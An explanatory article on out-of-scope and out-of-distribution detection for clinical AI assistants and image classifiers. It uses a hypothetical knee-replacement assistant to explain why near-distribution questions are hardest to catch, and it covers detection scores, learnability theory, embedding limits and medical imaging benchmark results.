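# Detecting out-of-scope questions in clinical AI, and why near-distribution questions are the hardest to catch

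## What counts as outside a clinical system's scope

Clinical AI systems do part of the work of medicine, such as reading scans, suggesting diagnoses or answering patients' questions. Developers build and test each system for a limited job, and its scope is the set of inputs that belong to that job, given its stated purpose, users, patients and sources. People regularly submit inputs outside this scope, and most systems produce some answer to whatever they receive, so someone has to decide which inputs should not get an answer and build a check that recognises them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the general task of deciding whether an input differs from the data behind a model or a system.

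A hypothetical hospital assistant is meant to answer questions from patients recovering from knee replacement about wound care, washing, movement and exercise, using the hospital's own leaflets. Questions about medicines go to the pharmacist. "When may I shower?" is therefore in scope when a knee patient asks it, but out of scope when a hip replacement patient does. "May I take ibuprofen with my blood thinner?" is out of scope even from a knee patient, because it concerns medicines. That combination can cause serious bleeding. Both out-of-scope questions are near-distribution, meaning that they closely resemble in-scope questions in topic and wording. A question about a late tax return is far-distribution, because it has no evident relation to the assistant's subject.

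A patient who gets tax advice from a knee assistant will probably notice that something is wrong, but an answer that ibuprofen is fine gives no such cue. The hip question is harder still to catch because a hip patient may never mention the hip. The question then reads the same as an in-scope one, and the system could distinguish the two only by using the patient's record.

### How such an assistant produces an answer

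The system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. The hospital steers it with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, for instance to discuss only recovery from knee replacement. The prompt is just more text for the model to process, so it makes off-topic answers less likely but does not rule them out.

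The developer can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to tie answers to the leaflets. The leaflets form the knowledge base, the fixed collection from which the assistant is meant to answer. A second, smaller model turns each passage and the patient's question into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The program then finds the passages closest to the question and gives both to the language model.

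A search can always find a closest passage, even when no passage is useful. Suppose the leaflets have a page on pain relief that mentions ibuprofen and another on blood-thinning injections, but neither covers taking the two together. A search for the ibuprofen question will find both pages, and the language model can write a fluent answer from them that neither page supports. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes both failures in RAG systems generally, where the search returns weakly related text and the model still writes a fluent reply.

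A gate is a separate check that decides whether a question goes on to the answering model. It typically scores how well each question fits the system's scope and passes those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A higher threshold stops more out-of-scope questions but also turns away more patients whose questions are in scope.

### Five boundaries that do not coincide

"Out of scope" can mean that a question falls outside the system's stated purpose, falls outside its training data, goes beyond what its knowledge base supports, exceeds the model's competence, or is one that a policy bars the system from answering. People often use the phrase without distinguishing these meanings.

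The hospital defines the system's purpose in writing. The hip question falls outside that purpose, no matter how well the software might answer it.

Defining scope by training data puts the boundary in a very different place. The tax question is clearly out of scope for a knee assistant, but a general language model was almost certainly trained on plenty of text about tax, and perhaps on none about this hospital's dressings. The training data is also hard to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that developers typically cannot know everything in datasets of this size. For text assistants, "unfamiliar" therefore usually has to mean unlike the knowledge base or unlike a sample of in-scope questions.

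Researchers use the term "answerability" for whether the knowledge base supports an answer to a question. A question can be within the system's purpose and still lack that support. If the leaflets never mention the waterproof dressing that one surgeon prefers, the system has no grounded answer when that surgeon's knee patients ask about showering. But the leaflets' general advice on keeping a wound dry may support a sensible answer to the hip patient.

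Competence depends on whether the model answers correctly. The model might correctly warn against ibuprofen, even though that question is out of scope, and then get the shower question wrong by taking the number of days from a passage about baths. It may also answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another, because a slight change of phrasing can change a generative model's output, as the FDA points out.

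A hospital's policy can put a question out of scope even when the topic, the sources and the model's ability would all allow an answer. Suppose a knee patient asks how to remove their stitches at home. The question is about wound care, the knowledge base includes instructions for community nurses on taking out stitches, and the model could explain the procedure accurately, but the hospital may still not want it to.

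A new leaflet provides the missing support and a better model may fix incompetence, but neither brings hip patients within the system's purpose. To include them, the hospital has to change that purpose, which can mean going back to a regulator if the system is a medical device.

### How regulators fix the purpose

In the United States, the relevant term is intended use. The federal definition, *Meaning of intended uses* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all be evidence of that intent. A manufacturer does not take on a new intended use merely by knowing that health care providers use an authorised device for something else. The regulation states no such exception for use by patients, who type the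 questions into a recovery assistant.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. It defines performance as the device's ability to achieve that purpose, and it prohibits labelling or advertising that suggests other uses. Evidence that a device performs well therefore concerns in-scope use and need not cover the hip patient.

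Generative models, which compose new text or images, fit these definitions awkwardly. The FDA's 2024 briefing for an advisory committee, which is not guidance, describes a hypothetical app into which a patient enters a herb and a drug to learn whether the literature reports an interaction. The agency generally treats such an app as low-risk and does not enforce device requirements against it. If the app used a generative model, it might also direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which would be an unplanned device function. A gate that inspects only questions would miss this, because the patient's question was within scope. The agency also thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to evaluate every conceivable input to such a system before release.

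The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The risks it covers include uncertainty about the bounds of intended use, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds two points relevant to the knee assistant. Patients may be less able than clinicians to judge whether an output is reliable. A tool can also cause safety problems by escalating, meaning passing the user to a clinician or an emergency service, too readily or too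 rarely. Comments closed on 19 October, with more than 500 submitted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it calls the first medical device software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The invented knee assistant also has a close real counterpart. RecovryAI develops what it calls procedure-specific assistants, the first of them for total hip and total knee replacement. Its study enrolled 525 hip and knee patients and produced more than 43,200 conversations for orthopaedic surgeons to review, according to Becker's Spine Review's *3 orthopedic practices complete FDA AI study* (2026). The company defines its products by operation, which sets the same boundary that the hip patient's shower question crosses.

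### Answerable and permitted

For an assistant with a fixed knowledge base, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues ask two independent questions: whether the knowledge base can support an answer, and whether policy permits one. Their table gives an action for each combination. The examples in brackets come from the knee assistant.

| | Policy permits an answer | Policy restricts an answer |
|---|---|---|
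| **Knowledge base supports an answer** | Answer from the sources (showering after knee replacement) | Refuse (removing one's own stitches) |
| **Knowledge base does not support an answer** | Abstain or redirect (ibuprofen with a blood thinner) | Abstain, and optionally flag the request (forging a sick note) |

Abstention here means withholding an answer for lack of grounds. The guardrails that come with language models mainly target toxic or unsafe content instead. The ibuprofen question is polite and harmless in intent, so such a filter is unlikely to stop it. Hostile messages can also be within scope. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues inspected messages from a real attack on a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot and found that its knowledge base could answer some of them.

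The table does not account for the assistant's purpose, as the hip patient's question shows. The leaflets may well support an answer about showering, and no ordinary content policy forbids one, so the question would fall in the top left cell and the assistant would answer it. A hospital could close this gap by treating the assistant's stated purpose as a policy. Its policy filter would then have to recognise a polite question from a patient the assistant was not meant to serve, which is much harder than recognising abuse.

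### Looking for errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

If the worry is wrong answers, it is fair to ask why a check should look for unfamiliar inputs at all. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it should look for likely errors. They consider a model *f* that classifies inputs, and write Ω(*x*) for the correct answer to input *x*. The model's scope is then the set of inputs it gets right:

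*D<sub>f</sub>* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

An ideal monitor accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. The set's boundary depends on the model, so replacing the model moves the boundary even if the hospital's purpose stays the same.

An ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor accepts any input from the same distribution as the training data. It can still reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly and accept familiar ones that the model gets wrong. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* (Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example of the second error. A cell sample from a dog with suspected lymphoma can match the training images in resolution and brightness and still get a bad prediction.

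"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no clear point at which the photographs stopped belonging to the original distribution.

Their main experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, using known labels that marked each image as familiar or unfamiliar, and measured how many of the classifier's errors it would have caught across 27 test sets and two types of neural network. The detector did best on novelty, where the correct label of every unfamiliar image is missing from the classifier's list, so any answer must be wrong. In most of these experiments, it still missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

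The 7% depends on the mix of inputs and could be much higher in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 images are novel and therefore misclassified, and the classifier errs on 6% of the other 950, it makes 57 errors on familiar images. A perfect OOD detector would catch the 50 errors on novel images but miss the other 57, which are more than half of the total.

The argument is convincing for image classifiers but only partly applies to the knee assistant. It requires a known correct answer, and free-text advice often has several acceptable ones. Unlike a classifier, which cannot be right about an image whose label it lacks, a language model can correctly answer a question about tax. Most importantly, a correct answer to the hip patient would count as within the model's scope, even though nobody tested the system for that purpose. A monitor for errors can therefore supplement a check that questions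 fit the system's purpose, but cannot replace it.

The meaning of "out-of-model-scope" is also not yet settled. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on aircraft landing systems, keeps Guérin and colleagues' definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the term to inputs that do not produce the internal features that a model's prediction relies on.

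### Measuring a gate

Four measures recur in the experiments. In-scope acceptance is the share of in-scope questions that the system answers. The false acceptance rate is the share of out-of-scope questions that it answers as if they were in scope. The refusal rate is the share of any given set of questions that it declines, and a high rate is good when the questions are out of scope, such as questions about tax. Over-refusal is declining questions that the system should have answered.

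Suppose the knee assistant receives 1,000 questions, 900 of them in scope, and its gate has an in-scope acceptance rate of 95% and a false acceptance rate of 20%. It rejects 45 in-scope questions and answers 20 of the 100 out-of-scope ones. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of out-of-scope questions it answers, but usually makes it reject more in-scope questions.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the gate's score ranks a randomly drawn in-scope question above a randomly drawn out-of-scope one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC averages over the out-of-scope questions in the test, so the choice of those questions can decide the result. A gate might always rank tax questions below in-scope ones but do no better than chance on questions like the one about ibuprofen.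 If nine in ten of the out-of-scope test questions are about tax and the rest are like the ibuprofen one, its AUROC is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the proportions are reversed, the same gate's AUROC is 0.55.

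## Theory: why nearby questions are harder to detect

A gate gives each question *x* a score *s*(*x*) and lets the question through if *s*(*x*) ≥ λ, where λ is a set threshold. The gate can separate two groups of questions only as far as their scores differ. Most scores reflect topic and wording, which near-distribution questions share with in-scope ones.

### Three common scores

Suppose the hospital trains a small classifier to sort questions into the knee assistant's four topics: wound care, washing, movement and exercise. The classifier turns each question into an embedding *z* and then computes a raw score *f<sub>k</sub>* for each topic *k*. The maximum softmax probability converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

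*s*(*x*) = max<sub>*k*</sub> [ exp(*f<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*c*</sub> exp(*f<sub>c</sub>*) ]

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as a simple starting point, and reported that the probability on its own is a misleading guide to confidence. The formula compares the four topics only with each other. Raw scores of 6, 1, 1 and 1 give a top probability of 0.98, and so do 1, −4, −4 and −4, because adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. A question that fits "washing" poorly and the other topics even worse can therefore score as high as one that fits "washing" well.

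The score can also be low for a question that is plainly in scope. "Can I shower and do my exercises on the same day?" belongs to two topics, so the classifier may give each a probability of about 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same problem with photographs that show several objects. Uncertainty-based scores separated familiar photographs of this kind from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

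Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding instead. The developer computes the average embedding μ<sub>*k*</sub> of the training questions on each topic, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest average, measured relative to that spread:

*s*(*x*) = −min<sub>*k*</sub> (*z* − μ<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − μ<sub>*k*</sub>)

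This works only if out-of-distribution inputs lie away from the training data in the embedding space. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), a study of medical imaging, states this assumption explicitly.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids assumptions about the shape of the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the program scales every embedding to length 1 and measures how far the new input lies from the *k*-th closest training example, *z*<sub>(*k*)</sub>:

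*s*(*x*) = −‖*z* − *z*<sub>(*k*)</sub>‖

If the stored embeddings represent leaflet passages and *k* is 1, this score ranks questions by similarity to the closest passage, which a RAG system often computes anyway. For all three scores, a developer can set the threshold using only in-scope questions, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

### What one threshold does to near and far questions

Suppose that the scores of in-scope and out-of-scope questions each follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with the same standard deviation, and that the two means lie *d* standard deviations apart. Write Φ(*t*) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *t*. If the threshold accepts 95% of in-scope questions, it sits 1.645 standard deviations below their mean, and

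AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

false acceptance rate = Φ(1.645 − *d*)

Let the far-distribution questions lie 3 standard deviations below the in-scope ones. The AUROC is then about 0.98, and the gate accepts about 9% of them. Let the near-distribution questions lie only 0.82 below. The AUROC falls to about 0.72, the value that researchers measured in a midwifery assistant, and the gate accepts about 80%. For 1,000 questions, of which 900 are in scope, the result is:

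| Questions | Received | Answered | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Near-distribution | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Far-distribution | 50 | 4 | 46 |

Nearly half of the patients the gate turns away had asked an in-scope question, and four in five of the near-distribution questions still got an answer. If the hospital raised the threshold until only 10% of the near-distribution questions passed, the gate would reject about 68% of in-scope questions, or roughly 610 of the 900.

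A developer could easily miss the problem if the test set contains few near-distribution questions. If 95% of the out-of-scope questions are far-distribution, the measured false acceptance rate is 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 12%. The same gate accepts 44% of out-of-scope questions in the table, where near and far questions are equally common.

Real scores need not follow normal curves, but the example is fairly close to measured results. For the softmax score, *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.839 and an average false positive rate of 52.6% at the 95% setting across three near-distribution image tests. Two normal curves with that AUROC would give a false positive rate of about 60%.

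Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, tested a confidence threshold on banking queries. They left half of the query types out of training and rejected any query on which a classifier's confidence fell below 0.9. This caught 42.5% of the queries of unseen types. On three company datasets with far fewer training examples per type, the same threshold caught 82% to 86%, but the system also handled in-scope queries much less well. The threshold's effect thus varied across datasets, which is a reason to set thresholds by their measured effect on in-scope questions.

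### Why the scores overlap

A classifier learns whatever helps it tell its own classes apart, and may discard the rest. For example, a knee assistant's topic classifier has to distinguish washing from exercise, but it doesn't need to track which joint a patient mentions, because the joint never changes the topic.

*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with points that have two coordinates. The first coordinate is enough to separate the two training classes, but only the second distinguishes the out-of-distribution points. After ordinary training, the network made little use of the second coordinate, and detection reached an AUROC of 0.67. The researchers then added contrastive training, which pulls altered copies of the same example together and pushes different examples apart, even within a class. The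 network then retained both coordinates, and the AUROC rose to 1.00.

Li and colleagues found the same loss with photographs. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

To estimate how well any score could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, the researchers trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both. It could not fully separate the two groups on the harder tests, even though it had seen unfamiliar examples that a real detector would not have. For the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the error was still above 5%. The classifier was linear, so its accuracy is only an approximate upper limit, but the result suggests that larger models reduce the overlap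 slowly.

Mahalanobis distance can also obscure a useful difference that is present in the embedding, because it adds up squared deviations over every direction. In an embedding with 200 independent directions, in-scope questions would have totals averaging 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A question that lies 3 standard deviations away in one direction, and is typical in the rest, adds only about 9 to its total, which is less than half the standard deviation of the totals.

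Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in two similar image datasets, which differed clearly in 120 directions and hardly at all in the others. Their remedy subtracts the distance to one average of the whole training set, which largely cancels the directions that all inputs share. This raised the AUROC on the image datasets from 0.750 to 0.811. On a benchmark of user requests, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 when they used the language model BERT without further training. After they trained BERT further on the in-scope requests, the original and corrected distances both reached about 0.98. Some inputs that researchers class as near-distribution are therefore quite detectable with well-chosen features, and a developer cannot judge how hard a test is from that label alone.

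### Measuring nearness

Winkens and colleagues proposed confusion log probability as a measure of that difficulty. They take labelled examples from both groups and train five classifiers on all the classes together, including the out-of-distribution ones. They then show the classifiers new out-of-distribution examples and record how much probability goes to in-distribution classes. If *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the average probability that the five classifiers give to class *k* for example *x*, then for *N* test examples

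CLP = log [ (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*k* in distribution</sub> *c<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) ]

A value near zero means the classifiers nearly always mistake the out-of-distribution examples for in-distribution ones, and a very negative value means they almost never do. Leopards scored −1.93 and oak trees −5.34 against a training set of ten classes that includes cats and dogs. With natural logarithms, those values correspond to average probabilities of about 15% and 0.5%.

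Detection was harder where the measure was higher. The paper's best method reached an AUROC of 0.783 on the near-distribution pair of datasets and 0.995 on a far-distribution pair, photographs against house numbers. The pairs also differ in the number of training classes, which could explain part of the gap, but the trend also appeared when the ten training classes stayed fixed and only the unfamiliar class changed. Contrastive training helped most with near-distribution data, though the improved network still mistook pickup trucks and buses for the cars and trucks in its training classes.

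This relationship is partly true by definition, because the measure counts questions as near when classifiers confuse them with in-scope ones. It is still informative, because the five classifiers learn from out-of-distribution examples and the detector does not. For the knee assistant, hip patients' questions would score close to the top of the scale. If a test had equal numbers of knee and hip questions with identical wording, well-calibrated classifiers would give the hip questions a 50% chance of being in scope, for a score of −0.69. A hospital can score a test set this way but not a live question, because the calculation requires labelled out-of-scope examples.

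A topic classifier with an "anything else" class trained on such examples can still miss nearby questions. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the "anything else" class, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was trained to recognise. Similarly, tax questions would be poor training examples for teaching the knee assistant to detect hip questions.

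### When the boundary cannot be learned

Better features cannot help when two people send the same text. Suppose that 80% of the patients who type "When may I shower?" have had a knee replaced and the other 20% a hip. A gate that has only the text must treat them all alike or choose at random, so it makes the wrong decision for at least 20% of them.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved something further. They treat incoming questions as a mixture of an in-scope distribution and an out-of-scope one:

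*D* = (1 − π) *D*<sub>in</sub> + π *D*<sub>out</sub>

Here π is the share of questions that are out of scope, and the developer does not know its value. The two distributions overlap if some set of inputs has a positive probability under both. An algorithm trains only on in-scope examples and produces a classifier. The classifier's risk is its expected loss, such as its error rate. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's average risk approaches that of the best available classifier at a rate that holds for every mixture under consideration.

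The impossibility theorem has three assumptions:

- The mixtures under consideration include every value of π from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and at least one mixture has overlap.
- Some available classifier can bring the risk on in-scope inputs, *R*<sub>in</sub>, as close to zero as desired.
- Some available classifier, possibly a different one, can do the same for the risk on out-of-scope inputs, *R*<sub>out</sub>. One that rejects everything would do.

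Under these assumptions, no algorithm can learn the task. The algorithm trains without out-of-scope examples, so it cannot adjust to π, and its risk is (1 − π)*R*<sub>in</sub> + π*R*<sub>out</sub>, which is linear in π. To match the best classifier both when nearly all questions are in scope and when nearly all are out of scope, it must bring both *R*<sub>in</sub> and *R*<sub>out</sub> towards zero. Its risk would then approach zero for every mixture in between, which is impossible when identical inputs require different decisions.

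The gate makes the fewest mistakes by passing the shower question if 80% of the people who send it are knee patients, and by stopping it if only 20% are. The developer can't tell which is the case from a training set made up of knee patients' questions, because it would look the same either way.

The theorem depends on overlap between the two groups, and similar groups need not overlap. Cats and dogs look alike, but a photograph rarely shows something that could be either. Fang and colleagues say only that some near-distribution tasks may involve overlap, and they leave a general theory of such tasks open. They suspect that detection is still learnable in some special cases with overlap and several in-scope classes. For far-distribution inputs, where a definite gap separates the two groups, they show that detection is learnable under suitable conditions and that the nearest-neighbour method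 can succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) again reaches impossibility theorems, in a theory fitted to the field's usual measures.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when in-scope and out-of-scope inputs don't overlap and the rate of learning is allowed to differ from case to case. It also gives an algorithm that works if the in-scope inputs occupy a convex region, one without dents or holes, that contains no out-of-scope inputs.

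The assumptions are more useful to a hospital than the conclusion, because the hospital can change some of them. It can train the gate on questions from both hip and knee patients, and estimate how often each group sends them. It can also give the gate information beyond the question's text, such as a link to the patient's record or the answer to an opening question about which operation the patient had. Either would remove most of the overlap.

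### Why embeddings capture topic better than answerability

Many near-distribution questions differ from in-scope ones by only a few words. Knee patients generally need to practise bending the joint, whereas some surgeons tell hip patients not to bend the hip past a right angle in the first weeks. Adding "after my hip replacement" to a question about bending down to put on socks can therefore reverse the right answer. Replacing paracetamol with ibuprofen in a question about blood thinners can do the same. Removing "not" from "May I exercise if my calf is not swollen?" turns it into a question about a possible blood clot.

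Such a change may move an embedding only slightly. Suppose a question has ten unrelated words, and its embedding is the average of their embeddings, which are all of equal length. Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing one word with an unrelated word gives a similarity of 0.9 between the old and new questions. If the replacement is a related word, such as one painkiller for another with a similarity of 0.8, the questions have a similarity of 0.98. Modern encoders, the models that produce embeddings, do more than average words, but they still fit the whole question into one list of numbers.

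Training adds to the problem because encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites often appear in the same surroundings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason encoders are insensitive to negation and antonyms. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews experiments in which BERT and two similar models still had difficulty with negation after further training on negated sentences.

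A medically trained encoder can still rate two different concepts as more similar than a term and its abbreviation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three encoders on pairs of medical terms. The medically trained one gave "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation RCC a similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.06 and 0.25 from two general encoders. But it gave "bladder" and "head-and-neck" 0.77, so a threshold low enough to match the abbreviation would also match these two different parts of the body. These are isolated examples, but the study recommends using rule-based categories for negation and uncertainty instead of relying on similarity.

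Embeddings can also fail to show whether a passage answers a question or is only similar to it. Retrieval systems usually encode questions and passages separately, so the question's embedding is the same whether or not the leaflets contain the answer. Adding one sentence about ibuprofen and blood thinners to a long passage could make the question answerable while hardly changing the passage's embedding. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026), which examines retrieval from tables, calls this mismatch between similarity and answerability the semantic-answerability gap. Modelling answerability explicitly improved the choice of table, but training for it transferred poorly to other subjects.

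*QureRadEmbed* (2026) similarly argues that the training of general encoders does not specify how much a mismatch in side, severity or measurement between radiology reports should count. Its remedy is to train an encoder to rank pairs of reports by how well they agree clinically. A knee assistant's developer could try the same approach if clinicians specified which differences matter.

Developers can also test an encoder before building a gate on it. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) checks whether an encoder places synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", closer together than distinct but related diseases, such as carpal and cubital tunnel syndrome. It compares each of four synonym pairs with each of six pairs of related diseases. For a demanding test of the gate itself, developers could use pairs of medical sentences like those generated in *A Symmetry-Matching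 Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which differ in one detail, such as the left or right knee, the drug or how often to take it.

Generating whole questions takes more work. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024) have a language model extract the factual claims from a news article and hide about a third of them at a time. The model then guesses the missing claims without access to the article. The program discards any guess that the article supports and turns the rest into questions that sound as though the article should answer them. In a sample of 216 questions, human annotators confirmed about 95% of the in-scope and out-of-scope labels. The same procedure could generate near-distribution questions from hospital leaflets, though clinicians would have to check them.

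### From difficulty to harm

A question that is hard to detect is not necessarily dangerous. For any group of out-of-scope questions, the expected harm from wrong answers is a product of five factors:

expected harm = arrival × acceptance × error × non-detection × severity

Arrival is the number of such questions the system receives, and acceptance is the share it answers. Error is the share of those answers that are wrong, and non-detection is the share of wrong answers the user doesn't notice. Severity is the average harm from an unnoticed wrong answer. Each factor applies to the cases left by the previous ones, so they can be multiplied even if they are not independent.

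The table takes arrival and acceptance from the earlier example and invents the other figures for illustration.

| | Near-distribution | Far-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, per 1,000 questions | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptance | 80% | 9% |
| Error | 10% | 30% |
| Non-detection | 80% | 20% |
| Unnoticed wrong answers, per 1,000 questions | 3.2 | 0.27 |

With these figures, near-distribution questions cause about 12 times as many unnoticed wrong answers, even though the model answers them more accurately. The evidence is stronger for some factors than for others.

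The evidence is strongest for acceptance, and comes from the experiments above. A language model behind the gate can also decline, but training that rewards helpfulness pushes it towards answering. As for arrival, Winkens and colleagues argue that near-distribution inputs are more common in practice, because a diagnostic system will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of disease but rarely a completely broken sensor. Their argument is plausible, but they give no counts, and a public chatbot may well receive more unrelated inputs than a hospital scanner does.

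A patient can see that tax advice does not belong in a knee assistant, but could plausibly miss a wrong answer to a question closer to the assistant's scope. Peng and colleagues, citing earlier work on company assistants, describe answers that look correct but are wrong as the most dangerous type of error. Their own experiments do not measure whether users notice such errors.

The argument is weakest on error rates. A capable language model may correctly answer a near-distribution question, such as the hip patient's question about showering, and may be more likely to do so because the question resembles ones it handles well. The danger would then be smaller than a high false acceptance rate suggests. If the model in the table were wrong on fewer than about 0.8% of near-distribution questions, those questions would cause fewer unnoticed wrong answers than far-distribution ones.

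Li and colleagues raise a related objection to detection in general. People often want a model to handle mild changes, such as images from another hospital, and a detector that flags every change would flag these too. When they trained an image network to be uncertain about unfamiliar examples, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. They also trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% setting, it accepted over 90% of the texts from two other datasets as familiar. One of those datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of the accepted examples correctly.

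However, a model's capability cannot always make up for missing information. A model cannot use medical knowledge alone to work out that the person asking about socks has a new hip, or that a surgeon privately prefers one dressing. It has to ask or have the information on record. Peng and colleagues chose news articles published after most of their models' training data ended, so that the models could not answer from memory. Their benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether a model notices a gap in a document, but it cannot measure how often general knowledge would have filled the gap correctly.

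Severity can reverse the ranking. A message about suicidal thoughts is far from the knee assistant's subject, but a bad reply to it could matter more than hundreds of wrong answers about bathing. Blocking the message at the gate is not enough, because the patient needs escalation. The product leaves out all harm from refusals, including harm to the 45 knee patients whom the example gate turned away. One of them may have been asking about a wound that had started to leak pus.

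## Experiments with medical image classifiers

Medical imaging researchers can test directly how distance from a classifier's training data affects detection, because they can collect images that differ from that data in known ways. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, arranged 14 datasets into three such tests and ran 24 detection methods on each. The methods include the three scores described earlier, and all of them work with an already trained classifier.

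### Grading the distance

One of the tests uses brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier on MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. They then graded other scans by how far they depart from that task:

- Shifted but in scope: MRI scans from a scanner model that the researchers had kept out of training, and scans made with a different MRI setting.
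- Near-distribution: MRI scans with damage from strokes, MRI scans with gliomas (a type of brain tumour), and CT scans of people from the original study.
- Far-distribution: MRI scans of the heart and the abdomen.

A scan from a new scanner still has a correct answer, because the person either has Alzheimer's disease or does not. A stroke scan shows a disease the classifier has no label for, but the classifier will still call it "Alzheimer's" or "normal". For the knee assistant, the scan from a new scanner is like a question from a knee patient who writes in an unfamiliar dialect, and the stroke scan is like the question from the hip patient.

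CT scans involve the same diagnoses, but shrinkage of the brain is harder to see on them, so Gutbrod and colleagues expected unreliable answers and graded these scans as near-distribution. The 2024 survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* instead treats a change in the type of imaging separately from "covariate shift", its term for changes in view, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group that leave the correct label unchanged.

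In the second test, a classifier has to recognise dividing cells in microscope images of tumour tissue. Images of other tumour types, from people and dogs, are near-distribution, while images of cervical cells and breast needle samples with different stains are far-distribution. In the third test, a classifier names the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery. Unfamiliar instruments in abdominal operations are near-distribution, while bowel polyps and cataract surgery are far-distribution.

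### Near and far results

The best method on average was an ensemble of Mahalanobis distances. It measures how far an image lies from the training data at every layer of the network, instead of only near the output, and takes a weighted sum of the results. ViM, which came second, combines the classifier's raw scores with a measure of how far an image's features deviate in directions where the training features hardly vary. The table gives the AUROC for both methods and for the top softmax probability, along with the median for all 24 methods.

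| Test | Distance | Mahalanobis ensemble | ViM | Median of 24 | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Near | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Brain scans | Far | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Tumour cells | Near | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Tumour cells | Far | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Surgery | Near | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Surgery | Far | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

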